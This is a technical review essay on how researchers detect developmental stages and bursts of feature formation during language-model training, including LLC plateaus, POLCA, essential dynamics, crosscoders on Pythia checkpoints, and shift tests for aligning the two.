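Large language models go through a similar collapse. Gopalani and Hu had four Pythia models, with 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters, answer 100 questions at early checkpoints. The average similarity of their last-layer activations rose from 0.4–0.65 at initialisation to above 0.9 within a few steps. In OLMo-2 7B, another openly released model, it fell from about 0.93 at step 150 to 0.43 at step 600. The symptoms therefore occur outside artificial tasks, but Gopalani and Hu intervened only on small models, so they haven't shown that slow attention learning causes plateaus in large ones.

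*A phase diagram for training and inference in language models* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports another early change, found by measuring how distinct each document's activations are from those of other documents and how many directions they vary in across its tokens. In the later layers of Pythia-1.4B, the share of documents whose activations were in the range typical of trained models rose from almost zero to a large majority between steps 256 and 512. This is about 0.5 to 1.1 billion tokens into training, well after the collapse and well before the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw the bump.

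### Transitions that the average loss hides

The average loss over many texts barely changes when a model learns a skill that few tokens require. If the skill lowers the loss by 2 on one token in a thousand, the average falls by 0.002. Larger transitions may also not show up in the loss curve when they overlap, as in the linear network with larger starting weights.

Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, developed a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation) to recover such transitions. It splits the loss by example and by direction of movement in weight space:

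1. At a series of checkpoints, they find the directions in which the loss curves most strongly, using the Hessian. Each new direction is perpendicular to those already chosen.
2. For every example x and direction b, they estimate how far the latest movement of the weights changed the loss on that example. The main term is ⟨b, ∇L(x; θ_t)⟩ × ⟨b, θ_(t+1) − θ_t⟩, the slope of the example's loss along b times the distance that the weights moved along b. A smaller term corrects for curvature.
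3. They add up these changes over training, which gives one curve for each example and direction.
4. Separately for each direction, they group examples whose curves have similar shapes. They date a group's breakthrough by the point where its curves bend most sharply.

The first test of POLCA used a three-layer transformer that learned to add three-digit numbers. Each token of the answer requires adding two digits, and some also require carrying a 1 from the column to the right. Grouping tokens by their ordinary loss curves largely separated the digit positions but not the carries. In the best of these groups for carrying, 51 percent of the tokens involved a carry, compared with 97 percent in POLCA's best group. About 36 percent of POLCA's groups had a breakthrough after step 1,000, when the average loss had already flattened. None of the groups from ordinary loss curves did.

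The comparison of best groups favours POLCA somewhat, because it regroups the tokens for every direction and so has more groups to choose from. But one group from the second direction alone was 90 percent carries, so POLCA's advantage is unlikely to come only from having more groups.

Kangaslahti and colleagues then applied POLCA to a 40-million-parameter model trained on English Wikipedia. They removed directions along which the average loss rose, and 22 of the remaining 26 had at least one group with a simple grammatical description. One group contained the words "to" and "from" after the first clause of a sentence. This evidence is weaker than the arithmetic result, because nobody knows in advance which skills a language model should acquire, and the team chose the final labels by hand.

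A breakthrough, or sharp fall in an example's loss, along one direction also need not change what the model does, because a simultaneous rise along another direction can leave the actual loss on that example almost unchanged. For each direction, Kangaslahti and colleagues discarded the tokens whose loss rose along it, on average 53 percent of tokens in the English experiment, so the remaining curves had to fall, though not necessarily suddenly. The method also needs closely spaced checkpoints. The arithmetic experiment used one every 20 steps, whereas most public Pythia checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart.

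### Essential dynamics

Essential dynamics takes its name from research on the movements of proteins. Olsson and colleagues were the first to use this kind of analysis to study how transformers develop, and Hoogland and colleagues turned it into a stage detector in 2024. The procedure has four steps:

1. Choose a set of inputs and keep it fixed for the whole run.
2. At every checkpoint, run the model on these inputs and join all its outputs into one long vector. For a language model, the outputs are the scores it assigns to possible next tokens.
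3. Apply principal component analysis (PCA) to the vectors from all checkpoints. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the outputs vary most over training.
4. Plot each checkpoint by its coordinates along the first two or three directions, and smooth the resulting path.

Two checkpoints with different weights but identical outputs map to the same point, so the path shows changes in behaviour on the chosen inputs. The LLC instead depends on the loss at nearby weights.

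Hoogland and colleagues looked for cusps, where the path stops and can turn sharply, and vertices, where it follows its best-fitting circle unusually closely. Near a vertex, the path's distance from the circle's centre barely changes. For example, the parabola y = 1 − x² has a vertex at its top, where the best-fitting circle has its centre at (0, ½). The squared distance from this centre to the parabola is ¼ + x⁴, so moving sideways by 0.1 from the top changes it by only 0.0001.

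A single plot could easily mislead, so they required a cusp or vertex at the same moment in all three plots of component pairs. The centres also had to be consistent with a single point, which they called a form. A form represents a set of outputs that the model circles for a while but may never produce. They suggest that a form may be a heuristic, a partial solution that is easy to learn for some inputs.

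The forms matched some of the LLC boundaries:

| Model | LLC boundary (step) | Matching form (step) | Clear in the loss curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 900 | None | No |
| Language | 6,500 | 7,000 | No |
| Language | 8,500 | None | No |
| Language | 17,000 | 17,700 | No |
| Regression | 1,000 | 2,500 | Yes |
| Regression | 40,000 | 34,500 | Yes |
| Regression | 126,000 | 106,100 | No |
| Regression | 320,000 | None | No |

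In the language model, both forms appear close to their LLC boundaries. In the regression model, one form appears at two and a half times the step of its boundary, and another appears 20,000 steps before its boundary. A further form, at step 168,900, has no LLC boundary near it. Hoogland and colleagues treated forms near a boundary as support for that boundary, and the unmatched form as a sign of a possible substage. Since they had an explanation for a form whether or not it fell near a boundary, it is hard to say what result would have counted against the method.

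A form consists of outputs, so researchers can inspect it for clues about what the model was learning, while an LLC value contains no comparable information about particular tokens. In the form at step 7,000, many of the largest positive values were at positions where the next token starts a new word, and many of the largest negative values were at positions where it continues the current word. Hoogland and colleagues associated the form at step 17,700 with induction patterns.

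### Turning points in a random walk

A path can have smooth curves and turning points even if nothing of interest happens along it. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, proved this for a walk that takes an independent random step at each moment. In a space with many more dimensions than steps, random steps are almost perpendicular to one another. The positions at two moments then resemble each other only through the steps they share, and this fixes the principal components. At step t of n, the coordinate along component k is proportional to

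cos(πkt/n),

and the component accounts for a share 6/(π²k²) of the variance.

Since cos 2θ = 2cos²θ − 1, plotting a random walk's second component against its first gives a parabola. The turning point lies exactly halfway through the walk, where nothing has happened. The walk's first three components account for 61, 15 and 7 percent of the variance, compared with 56, 15 and 7 percent in the language model of Hoogland and colleagues. A few dominant components are therefore no evidence of simple or staged development, although the similarity doesn't show that training is a random walk.

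Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein also analysed ResNet-50, an image classifier with about 25 million weights. In the middle of training, the path of its weights looked almost the same as a random walk, except that it moved more along the first component. Essential dynamics uses outputs rather than weights, so the comparison does not transfer directly, but the mathematics applies to any sequence of high-dimensional vectors that moves like a random walk.

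Requiring a match in all three plots gives some protection against false positives from random walks. In an ideal random walk, the plot of the third component against the first has no bend at the halfway point, so the parabola's turning point there would not count as a form. In real training, however, step sizes change, checkpoints may be unevenly spaced, and researchers look for vertices in smoothed curves, so a distorted random walk might pass the test.

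Hoogland and colleagues knew of the problem in 2024 and proposed treating these curves as the null hypothesis. They plotted the components over time beside those of a simulated random walk and found that the two resembled each other only during parts of training. They compared the plots by eye and did not estimate how often a random path would produce a form. In the 2025 version, they define stages by the LLC alone, and their four-step method no longer includes essential dynamics. They cite Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein on the difficulty of studying loss landscapes with dimensionality reduction.

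Carroll, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) used the same technique in *Dynamics of Transient Structure in In-Context Linear Regression Transformers*. They trained models to infer a hidden linear rule from examples, as in the regression experiment above, but drew the rules from a fixed set of M. A model can solve this task with ridge regression, which works for any rule, or it can specialise in the M rules from training. They trained a two-layer transformer for each of 24 values of M, including infinity, and applied PCA to the outputs of all the models together, so that every model's training path could be plotted in the same space. They then projected the outputs of the two ideal solutions into this space as reference points, without having used them to fit the PCA.

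With very few rules, the paths led straight to the specialised solution, and with 362 or more they led to the general solution and stayed there. With 16 to 128 rules, the paths bent towards the general solution before turning away to the specialised one. Carroll and colleagues checked this turn by separately measuring the loss on rules that were not in the training set. That loss fell and then rose again, as expected if a model first learns a general method and later loses it. With 128 rules, it was lowest at step 14,700. They say they trust the turning points only because the two measurements agree.

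Even here the map depended on the choice of checkpoints, and using only evenly spaced ones gave noticeably different curves from using ones spaced logarithmically in training time. The LLC estimates that Carroll and colleagues used to explain the turn came from fully trained models, so they don't show whether an LLC curve would have levelled off at the same step.

To address the random-walk objection, researchers could take the recorded change in outputs between each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, keep its size and timing, and reverse its direction at random. Repeating the run with new random seeds would not answer the objection, because in high dimensions the turning point of a random walk falls in the same place every time. Rebuilding the path many times with randomly reversed changes, using the same smoothing and the same rule for finding forms, would show how often and where forms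 arise by chance. A form in the real path would count as a boundary only if the random paths rarely had one as pronounced at that step. Researchers would still need an independent measurement, like that of Carroll and colleagues, to establish what had changed.

| Detector | Computed on | What a boundary means | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLC plateau | The loss at a checkpoint and at nearby weights | Degeneracy briefly stops changing | Developments too small to affect the estimate for the whole model |
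| Loss plateau | The average loss | The loss stalls, then drops | Skills that few tokens need, overlapping transitions, and changes at constant loss |
| POLCA | The loss of each example along chosen weight directions | A group of examples improves together along one direction | Changes outside the chosen directions or between widely spaced checkpoints |
| Essential dynamics | Outputs on fixed inputs | The path of the outputs turns or circles a point | Internal changes that leave these outputs the same |

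## What counts as a burst of feature formation

The detectors described so far divide training into stages without identifying any features. To determine when features form, researchers need a fixed list of features to track across checkpoints and a rule for deciding when each one has formed. When a burst of feature formation appears, and sometimes whether one appears at all, depends on how researchers build the list and which rule they choose.

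### A crosscoder over checkpoints

Separately trained sparse autoencoders (SAEs) don't share a list of features. *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* (Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues, 2024) introduced the crosscoder to give several layers or several models a single list. *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training* (Ge, Shu and colleagues, 2025) adapted the crosscoder to the checkpoints of one training run.

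They run the same text through every checkpoint t and record the activation vector x_t at a chosen layer. Each checkpoint has its own encoder matrix E_t. The crosscoder adds the encoders' outputs together to get one shared list of coefficients:

c = σ(Σ_t E_t x_t + b).

The function σ sets small values to zero, and b is a constant offset. Each checkpoint also has its own decoder, which rebuilds that checkpoint's activations from the shared coefficients:

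x̂_t = Σ_j c_j f_(j,t) + b_t.

Here f_(j,t) is the vector of feature j at checkpoint t, and its length ‖f_(j,t)‖ is the decoder norm. Every checkpoint uses the same coefficient c_j, so a feature responds to the same inputs throughout training, but its direction and length can change. A feature that only rotates therefore keeps the same index j, which removes one source of the false positives that Barez and colleagues warned about. False positives can still occur when a feature begins to respond to different inputs, because the crosscoder may then record a new feature.

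Training minimises

Σ_t ‖x_t − x̂_t‖² + λ Σ_t Σ_j Ω(c_j ‖f_(j,t)‖).

As in an SAE, the loss combines reconstruction error with a sparsity term. The sparsity term has weight λ and penalises each feature's contribution at each checkpoint by an amount Ω. In the original crosscoder, Ω is the size of the contribution, so the term is an L1 penalty.

A simplified case shows why this loss pushes the decoder norm towards zero wherever a feature is absent. Suppose a feature has a coefficient of 1 when active, and its true strength at some checkpoint is s. If the crosscoder gives it a decoder norm of r, the feature adds (s − r)² + λr to the loss. This is smallest when r = s − λ/2, or when r is zero if that value is negative. When the feature is absent, s is zero, so any positive norm adds both error and penalty. With λ = 0.2, a feature of strength 1 gets a norm of 0.9, while one of strength 0.08 gets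 a norm of 0 even though it is present.

Ge and colleagues use a different penalty to reduce this shrinkage. Their Ω is tanh, which levels off at 1, so it penalises a large contribution hardly more than a moderate one. A further factor penalises features that are active on a large share of tokens. They also use a gate that turns a feature off at a checkpoint unless its contribution there exceeds a learned threshold. With this gate, an absent feature's norm stays slightly above zero, so any rule for dating features needs a threshold.

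### From decoder norms to onset dates

The absolute height of a decoder norm has no meaning, because multiplying a feature's coefficients by a constant and dividing its vectors by the same constant leaves every reconstruction unchanged. He, Shen and colleagues (2026) explain this in *Learning to Read Out*, where they fit a crosscoder to a model's output weights instead of its activations. Researchers therefore divide each feature's norms by their maximum and study the shape of the curve. The onset is the first checkpoint at which the curve passes a stated fraction of the maximum.

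Take an invented feature that responds to chess notation, in a run with eight saved checkpoints:

| Step | Decoder norm | Share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.06 | 3% |
| 1,000 | 0.24 | 12% |
| 2,000 | 0.54 | 27% |
| 3,000 | 0.76 | 38% |
| 4,000 | 1.04 | 52% |
| 14,000 | 1.70 | 85% |
| 34,000 | 2.00 | 100% |
| 143,000 | 1.86 | 93% |

With a threshold of 30 percent, the onset is at step 3,000. Lowering the threshold to 10 percent moves the onset to step 1,000 (about 2 billion tokens in the Pythia models), and raising it to 80 percent moves it to step 14,000 (about 29 billion tokens). A low threshold is useful for dating when a feature first appears, and a high one for dating when it is mature.

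The threshold can also create or remove a burst. Suppose a thousand features start to grow at step 1,000 but at very different rates. A 10 percent threshold would place most of their onsets within a few checkpoints, while an 80 percent threshold would spread them over the rest of training.

Researchers must also choose a time scale, which can change which interval counts as a burst. If 3,000 features have their onset between steps 512 and 1,000, and another 3,000 between steps 14,000 and 21,000, the first interval has the higher rate per training step, at about 6.1 features compared with 0.4. Per unit of natural-log time, the second interval has the higher rate, at about 7,400 features compared with 4,500. Any comparison between bursts and stage boundaries should use the same time scale for both.

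Ge and colleagues used linear probes, which are simple classifiers, to test whether the decoder norm measures the presence of a feature. They trained a probe on each checkpoint's activations to predict whether a given feature was active, and compared its error with the decoder norm at that checkpoint. If the norm is a good measure, the error should be high where the norm is low. The correlation between error and norm averaged −0.867 across features, with a standard deviation of 0.153.

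This is good evidence that the norm roughly tracks whether a feature is present. It is weaker evidence for exactly when a feature forms, because two curves can correlate strongly over 32 checkpoints even if one rises a few checkpoints before the other. The test also used a dictionary of 6,144 features, while the main results for the same model come from one sixteen times as large.

The norm is also a relative measure, because Ge and colleagues rescale the activations to the same average length at every checkpoint. If everything else in the activations shrinks, a feature that hasn't changed will appear to grow. They saw this kind of effect in a GPT-2 model, where large position embeddings dominated the early activations and made the features present at the start look weaker than they were.

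### What formed in the Pythia models

Ge and colleagues studied activations from one middle layer of each of two models, layer 6 of Pythia-160M and layer 16 of Pythia-6.9B. They used 32 of the 154 public checkpoints, including all 20 before step 10,000. They trained crosscoders with 6,144 to 98,304 features on the smaller model and one with 32,768 features on the larger. The crosscoders reconstructed each checkpoint's activations about as well as SAEs trained on that checkpoint alone, so sharing one list of features across checkpoints reduced accuracy only a little.

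Most features followed one of two patterns. Initialisation features were present in the random network before training. Their norms dropped suddenly and recovered around step 128, then slowly decayed. Emergent features mostly began to form around step 1,000 (about 2.1 billion tokens) and peaked at many different times afterwards. A smaller number appeared only late in training.

The concentration of feature onsets near step 1,000 is the main evidence for a burst of feature formation in a language model. It appears in plots of 50 randomly chosen features for each model, but Ge and colleagues state no threshold for onset and give no count of onsets per interval. The pattern is clear enough that a count would probably confirm it, but its size is unknown. The burst is also only in onsets. The features peak at widely different times, so a count of features reaching full strength could look quite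 different.

Earlier research on toy models suggested that each sudden drop in loss might correspond to features appearing abruptly. Ge and colleagues therefore measured how long each emergent feature took to grow from its first appearance to its peak. Some features formed abruptly and others gradually, so a burst can contain both.

Most emergent features persisted once they had formed, with a decoder norm above 0.3 at more than 60 percent of checkpoints. Counting checkpoints can misrepresent how long a feature lasts, because checkpoints are much denser early in training. A feature present from step 1,000 to step 9,000 would cover nine checkpoints but only 6 percent of training, while one present from step 47,000 to the end would cover eight checkpoints and two thirds of training.

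Ge and colleagues also compared each emergent feature's direction across checkpoints. Directions before and after step 1,000 were nearly orthogonal. The features then rotated more slowly, and their final directions still resembled their directions just after that step. Ge and colleagues describe this as a turning point at which features change direction, but the result fits just as well with features that had no real direction before step 1,000. An emergent feature's vector is very short before then, so its direction means little, and unrelated directions in a space of 768 dimensions are nearly orthogonal by default.

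More complex features tended to peak later. A language model rated the complexity of 100 randomly chosen emergent features from 1 (a single word or token) to 5 (varied contexts with a common theme), based on the texts that activated them most. The correlation between this rating and peak time was 0.309, which is unlikely to be chance, but complexity accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in peak times.

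In Pythia-6.9B, the team used simple rules to find features of known types. Previous-token features, which respond to whatever follows a particular token, appeared around steps 1,000 to 5,000. Most induction features, which respond when a token recurs and help predict what followed it before, appeared between steps 10,000 and 100,000, as did most features sensitive to the wider context. This order makes sense because the induction circuit depends on previous-token information. The dates are more puzzling, because the window in which Olsson and colleagues saw induction heads form corresponds to about steps 1,200 to 2,400 in Pythia, well before most of these induction features appeared.

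### Statistical learning and feature learning

The loss falls rapidly before step 1,000, although few emergent features have formed by then. Ge and colleagues explain this by dividing training into two phases. In the statistical learning phase, the model learns how often tokens and pairs of tokens occur. In the feature learning phase, it forms many sparse features in superposition.

Their evidence for the first phase comes from comparing the model's predictions with unigram frequencies (how often each token occurs) and bigram frequencies (how often each token follows another). They estimated both from 10 million tokens and made the comparison using the KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Both divergences fell quickly to low values early in training. Around the same time, the training loss approached the lowest value a model could reach from these frequencies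 alone.

The evidence for a change in superposition comes from feature dimensionality, which Elhage and colleagues had defined for toy models. It measures how much of a dimension a feature has to itself:

D_j = ‖f_j‖² / Σ_k (f̂_j · f_k)².

Here f̂_j is f_j scaled to length 1, and the sum runs over all features, including j itself. A feature that is perpendicular to all the others has a dimensionality of 1. Five features of equal length arranged as a pentagon in two dimensions have 0.4 each, so their total is 2, the number of dimensions available. Features that interfere more than necessary have a lower total.

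In both Pythia models, total feature dimensionality fell and then rose around the turning point. With the largest dictionary, it eventually reached about 70 percent of the available dimensions in Pythia-160M. The share was smaller in Pythia-6.9B, probably because its dictionary was small relative to the model's 4,096 dimensions. Ge and colleagues suggest that the initialisation features were compressed to make room for the emergent ones.

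The two phases are a plausible summary, but their names make them sound more different than they are. A model can't predict which token follows another unless its activations represent the current token. The initialisation features could provide this information, and Ge and colleagues found that such features in the GPT-2 model mostly concerned individual tokens. The change near step 1,000 may therefore be from simple features to more complex ones, rather than from statistics to features. The number of phases also depends on the method. *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training* (2024), which trains a chain of SAEs from one checkpoint to the next, divides feature development into three phases: initialisation and warm-up, emergent, and convergent.

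### How the method changes the burst

Ge and colleagues found the burst near step 1,000 in two more Pythia-160M runs with different random seeds, in GPT-2, and when they used a different collection of text for the crosscoder. Halving the number of checkpoints to 16 gave nearly the same curves with less detail. However, the Pythia runs share a training schedule, so we can't tell from them whether the burst depends on some part of that schedule, such as the way the learning rate changes.

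The date of a burst is only approximate. No public checkpoint lies between steps 512 and 1,000, so a feature first visible at step 1,000 could have formed at any point in those 488 steps. Researchers who only need to compare checkpoints don't have to date features. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), for instance, compares a feature's decoder norm at selected checkpoints.

The choice of layer matters more. Most middle layers of Pythia-160M behaved like layer 6, but most features in layers 0 and 1 existed from initialisation. A study of only layers 0 and 1 might have found no large burst.

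Dictionary size affects the count through feature splitting, in which a larger dictionary divides one feature into several. In a crosscoder, the division can be across time. Ge and colleagues found three features in Pythia-160M that all responded to long passages of repeated text. Each existed during a different part of training, appearing and disappearing abruptly. When they searched for similar features in dictionaries of different sizes, they found more in the larger ones:

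| Features in the dictionary | Features for repeated text |
|---|---|
| 6,144 | 3 |
| 12,288 | 4 |
| 24,576 | 6 |
| 49,152 | 7 |
| 98,304 | 8 |

With every dictionary, almost exactly one of these features was active at each checkpoint after step 2,000. The model seems to have represented repeated text continuously, yet counting onsets would give between three and eight separate formations. Splitting might also explain why the induction features in Pythia-6.9B seem to form so late, if the rule selected later versions of features that had formed earlier. Ge and colleagues did not test this.

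They argue that splitting should be rare because it wastes space in the dictionary, and they observed it mainly in features that are often active. The sparsity term doesn't prevent splitting because it sums contributions checkpoint by checkpoint, so one feature that lasts for 20 checkpoints adds the same penalty as two identical features that last for 10 each. Only the dictionary's limited size discourages splitting, which is consistent with the larger dictionaries containing more splits.

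Building the list of features differently can move the burst by tens of thousands of steps. In *The Birth of Knowledge*, Sawmya, Adler and Shavit (2025) trained an SAE on the final checkpoint of Pythia-12B, then applied it to earlier checkpoints, using exam questions as inputs, to track which of its labelled concepts became active. Fewer than 3 percent of the concepts were active during the first 1,000 steps. The largest increase, of 55.9 percentage points, came between steps 30,000 and 40,000, just after a fall of 31.8 points.

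The two studies differ in model size, inputs and dictionary size, so the gap could have several causes. One may be that an SAE trained on the final checkpoint can detect a feature only when the feature points in roughly its final direction. Ge and colleagues found that features keep rotating long after they form, so the late increase could mark when existing features approached their final directions. The fall before that increase is hard to explain if the method simply counts features as they form.

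### Features that a sparsity penalty misdates

A crosscoder can also give a feature a near-zero norm at a checkpoint where the feature is present. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) studied this error in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* by comparing the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. A crosscoder with an L1 penalty identified 3,176 features as exclusive to the chat model, but most of them turned out not to be exclusive.

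Minder and colleagues identified two causes. In complete shrinkage, a feature is weaker in the base model, and the L1 penalty reduces its norm there to zero, as with the feature of strength 0.08. In latent decoupling, the base model contains the feature, but the crosscoder represents it there with other features. This can happen because the L1 penalty is the same for one shared feature as for two separate ones.

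They test for both errors with latent scaling, which finds the multiple of a supposedly exclusive feature that best fits the base model's activations, then divides it by the corresponding multiple for the chat model. A ratio near zero indicates that the feature is exclusive, and a ratio near one indicates that both models have it. They distinguish decoupling from shrinkage by applying the test separately to the crosscoder's reconstruction and to its remaining error.

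The errors became much rarer with BatchTopK, which keeps a fixed number of the largest contributions in each batch and doesn't penalize the norms. Its norms also predicted which features mattered. Minder and colleagues took the half of the selected features that looked most specific to the chat model, added them to the base model's activations, and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. This closed 50 percent of the gap between the two models' predictions over the first nine tokens of a response, compared with 6 percent for the other half. With the L1 crosscoder, ranking features by norm did not separate the useful ones from the rest.

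Across checkpoints, shrinkage would make measured onsets too late, since a feature is weakest when it has just begun to form. Decoupling would make a feature that was there all along seem to disappear and a new one seem to form. The tanh penalty of Ge and colleagues protects strong contributions from shrinkage, but for very weak ones it rises as steeply as the L1 penalty, so some risk remains, though their probe results make widespread shrinkage unlikely. Latent scaling between neighbouring checkpoints would test the onset dates more directly. Even then, a crosscoder can't distinguish a new feature from an old one that has started to respond to different inputs, as Minder and colleagues stress.

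Competition for space in the dictionary can also distort the count. In *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues point out that a feature shared by two models incurs the sparsity penalty twice but also reduces the reconstruction error twice, so if it is worth including at all, it is worth twice as much as an otherwise equal feature found in only one model. In real models, they found that exclusive features were active about ten times as often as shared ones and often responded to unrelated things. In experiments with artificial data, the higher activity appeared only when the dictionary had little spare capacity, which suggests that exclusive features have to combine several functions to be included.

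The same reasoning applies more strongly to 32 checkpoints. A feature present at 20 of them brings ten times the benefit of one that is equally useful at each checkpoint but present at only two, so a crosscoder will tend to miss short-lived features or merge them. This bias may partly explain the finding that most features persist. The selection of checkpoints adds another bias, because 20 of the 32 come from the first 7 percent of training. That period therefore gets more weight in the crosscoder's training than its length would justify.

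### Why a count does not define a stage

Even a perfect count would weight every feature equally, although features differ greatly in how much they affect the model's predictions. Ge and colleagues measured this effect for a few tasks, including choosing the right verb when a phrase separates it from its subject, as in "The teachers near the desk are". They estimated each feature's importance by multiplying how much its coefficient changed when the subject switched between singular and plural by how much that coefficient affected the model's preference for the correct verb.

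In Pythia-160M, removing a few tens of the most important features, out of a dictionary of 98,304, disrupted performance on this task, and keeping only a few tens restored most of it. An interval in which 30 features form could therefore change the model's abilities more than one in which thousands form. In a harder task, identifying which of two people receives an object, removing the top features still damaged performance, but keeping only those features did not restore it. A small set of features may therefore be necessary for a skill but not sufficient.

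The importance of a feature also changes after its onset. In the verb task, features for plural nouns appeared first, followed by features that mark the phrase between subject and verb or the end of that phrase. Three of these later features were then, in turn, the largest contributor. Each switch changed how the model solved the task, but a list of onset dates would not record these switches because the features already existed.

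In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) divided the activations of seven language models into components at eight checkpoints. They then searched for small sets of components that could either rebuild the activations or keep the model's predictions nearly unchanged. Rebuilding the activations typically took 73 percent of the components, while preserving predictions took 6.6 percent. The components came from standard matrix methods rather than SAEs, and both figures depend on how strongly the search penalised large sets. Still, a crosscoder also learns its features by rebuilding activations, which means many of its features may have little effect on predictions.

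Weighting each onset by the feature's effect on predictions would give a more meaningful curve than a plain count. But the weights would depend on the task, since a feature that matters for predicting verbs may not matter for predicting repeated text. Weighting by the effect on average loss would avoid choosing a task, but it would give little weight to skills that few tokens require. The same problem arises when researchers look for stages in the loss curve.

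## What it would mean for a boundary and a burst to coincide

The claim that features form at stage boundaries can mean several things, some of which contradict each other. A test has to specify which pattern counts as agreement, how close in training a boundary and a burst of new features must be, and how often the two would fall that close by chance. It also has to rule out causes that could affect both, such as the learning rate.

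### Three versions of the claim

In the simplest sense, a burst coincides with a boundary if more features have their onset in the checkpoint interval that contains the boundary than in the intervals around it. This definition is probably wrong for boundaries based on the local learning coefficient (LLC). Hoogland and colleagues describe these boundaries as "brief pauses" in the LLC curve, so if new features change the degeneracy, few of them should form there.

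Their theory suggests a burst between boundaries, with onsets becoming frequent after one boundary and rare by the next. In their language model, the induction heads formed between the boundaries at steps 8,500 and 17,000, so a burst of induction features centred on step 17,000 would count against this prediction. The stages cover the whole run, so every burst falls inside one of them, and the testable prediction is that onsets are rare at the boundaries. Researchers would also need to decide in advance what they expect in stages where the LLC falls, since the model may be losing structure then.

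For a loss plateau, we would instead expect a burst at the end, where the loss drops. The measured timing still depends on the onset threshold. In Gopalani and Hu's experiments, the useful attention pattern began to form well before the drop, so a low threshold could put the burst inside the plateau and a high one could put it at the end.

The weakest version requires only that the events occur in the same order. Suppose that, judging by the stages, four kinds of structure form in a certain order, and the features appear in that order but at different times. Four events can occur in 24 orders, so a random order would match about 4 percent of the time. With three events, the figure is 17 percent. Some orders are impossible, however. The induction circuit needs information about previous tokens, so features that carry this information should appear before it, whether or not they are related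 to the LLC. Excluding the impossible orders leaves 12 of the 24 and raises the chance of a match to 8 percent.

All three versions need boundaries that researchers have fixed without looking at the features. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025), a study of small models that learn to sort numbers, places stage boundaries partly where the loss or complexity measures change and partly where the patterns in the attention heads visibly change. Such boundaries are useful for describing a run, but they would agree with changes in internal structure by construction. The study also discusses the stricter alternative of always putting boundaries at the minima and maxima of chosen measures.

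### Clocks and checkpoints

Comparing dates from different runs requires a common clock. A training step of the Pythia models of Biderman and colleagues covers about twenty times as many tokens as a step of the language model of Hoogland and colleagues. The LLC boundaries of that small model can be converted to Pythia steps by matching either the number of tokens or the share of training completed:

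| LLC boundary in the small model (step) | Pythia step with the same number of tokens | Pythia step at the same share of training |
|---|---|---|
| 900 | about 40 | about 2,600 |
| 6,500 | about 300 | about 18,600 |
| 8,500 | about 400 | about 24,300 |
| 17,000 | about 800 | about 48,600 |

On the first clock, all four boundaries come before Pythia's burst near step 1,000, and on the second they all come after it. Neither clock is clearly right, because the models also differ in size, architecture and learning rate. Only measuring the boundaries and the burst in the same run avoids this problem.

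Within one run, onset rates and distances are best measured in log time, to match the log-time slopes that Hoogland and colleagues use to find plateaus. The spacing of saved checkpoints still limits precision, more for plateaus than for onsets. Finding an LLC plateau requires comparing slopes on both sides, so a plateau reported at step 1,000 in Pythia could lie anywhere between the neighbouring checkpoints at steps 512 and 2,000, whereas a feature first seen at step 1,000 must have formed between steps 512 and 1,000. A burst at step 600 and a plateau at step 1,400 might therefore both be dated to step 1,000, so "near step 1,000" can only mean between the neighbouring checkpoints.

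A tolerance makes chance matches more likely. If a run has 31 checkpoint intervals and four boundaries, and a burst counts as a match when it is at most one interval from a boundary, up to 12 intervals count as matches. A burst in a randomly chosen interval would then match a boundary up to 39 percent of the time.

### Testing alignment against chance

Ordinary correlation tests are unreliable here because neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other. Harris (2020), in *A Shift Test for Independence in Generic Time Series*, simulated pairs of unrelated series, each with a 10 percent chance of moving to a random state at every step. A standard test usually found a false link. Harris's alternative slides one series along the other and checks whether the association is stronger in the original alignment than in the shifted ones. In 1,000 simulated pairs, this test wrongly found a link 10 times.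 When the series were linked, it found the link 869 times.

A circular shift is a simple variant in which values pushed off the end of a series reappear at the beginning. It keeps each series' pattern of bursts and quiet periods and breaks only the alignment between the series. He et al. used circular shifts to test whether several measures of change in a model peak together. Their test doesn't involve the loss landscape, but researchers could adapt it to onsets and boundaries.

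Suppose an invented run has 12 checkpoint intervals of equal length in log time and 100 features, with stage boundaries in intervals 4 and 8:

| Interval | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Onsets | 2 | 5 | 30 | 8 | 4 | 6 | 25 | 7 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Boundary | | | | yes | | | | yes | | | | |

We can test for bursts at the boundaries by adding the onsets in the two boundary intervals, which gives 8 + 7 = 15. We then move both boundaries along one interval at a time, wrapping around at the end, and repeat the sum. The 11 shifted totals are 7, 11, 29, 8, 5, 10, 34, 9, 6, 11 and 55. Three of these are at least 15. Including the original alignment, 4 of the 12 positions have a total of at least 15, so the p-value is 4/12, or 0.33. This gives no support for bursts at the boundaries.

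A test for bursts that end at the boundaries measures how far the count falls from the interval before each boundary to the boundary interval. The falls are 30 − 8 = 22 and 25 − 7 = 18, which total 40. The largest total from any shift is 25, so the p-value is 1/12, or 0.08. The same data are evidence for one version of the claim but not for another. A researcher who tried both and reported the better result would roughly double the risk of a false positive.

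Even a perfect alignment in this example could not give a p-value below 1/12. *fastC-GC and fastC-GC* (2026), a study of how to infer links between time series, gives the general formula. If a series has L positions, the p-value is the number of positions that do at least as well as the original, counting the original, divided by L. A study with 32 checkpoints has 31 intervals, so its smallest possible p-value is 1/31, or about 0.03. If one other shift matches the original alignment, the p-value doubles to about 0.06. A study that tested several detectors, thresholds or versions of the claim could therefore not get a significant result after correcting for the number of tests.

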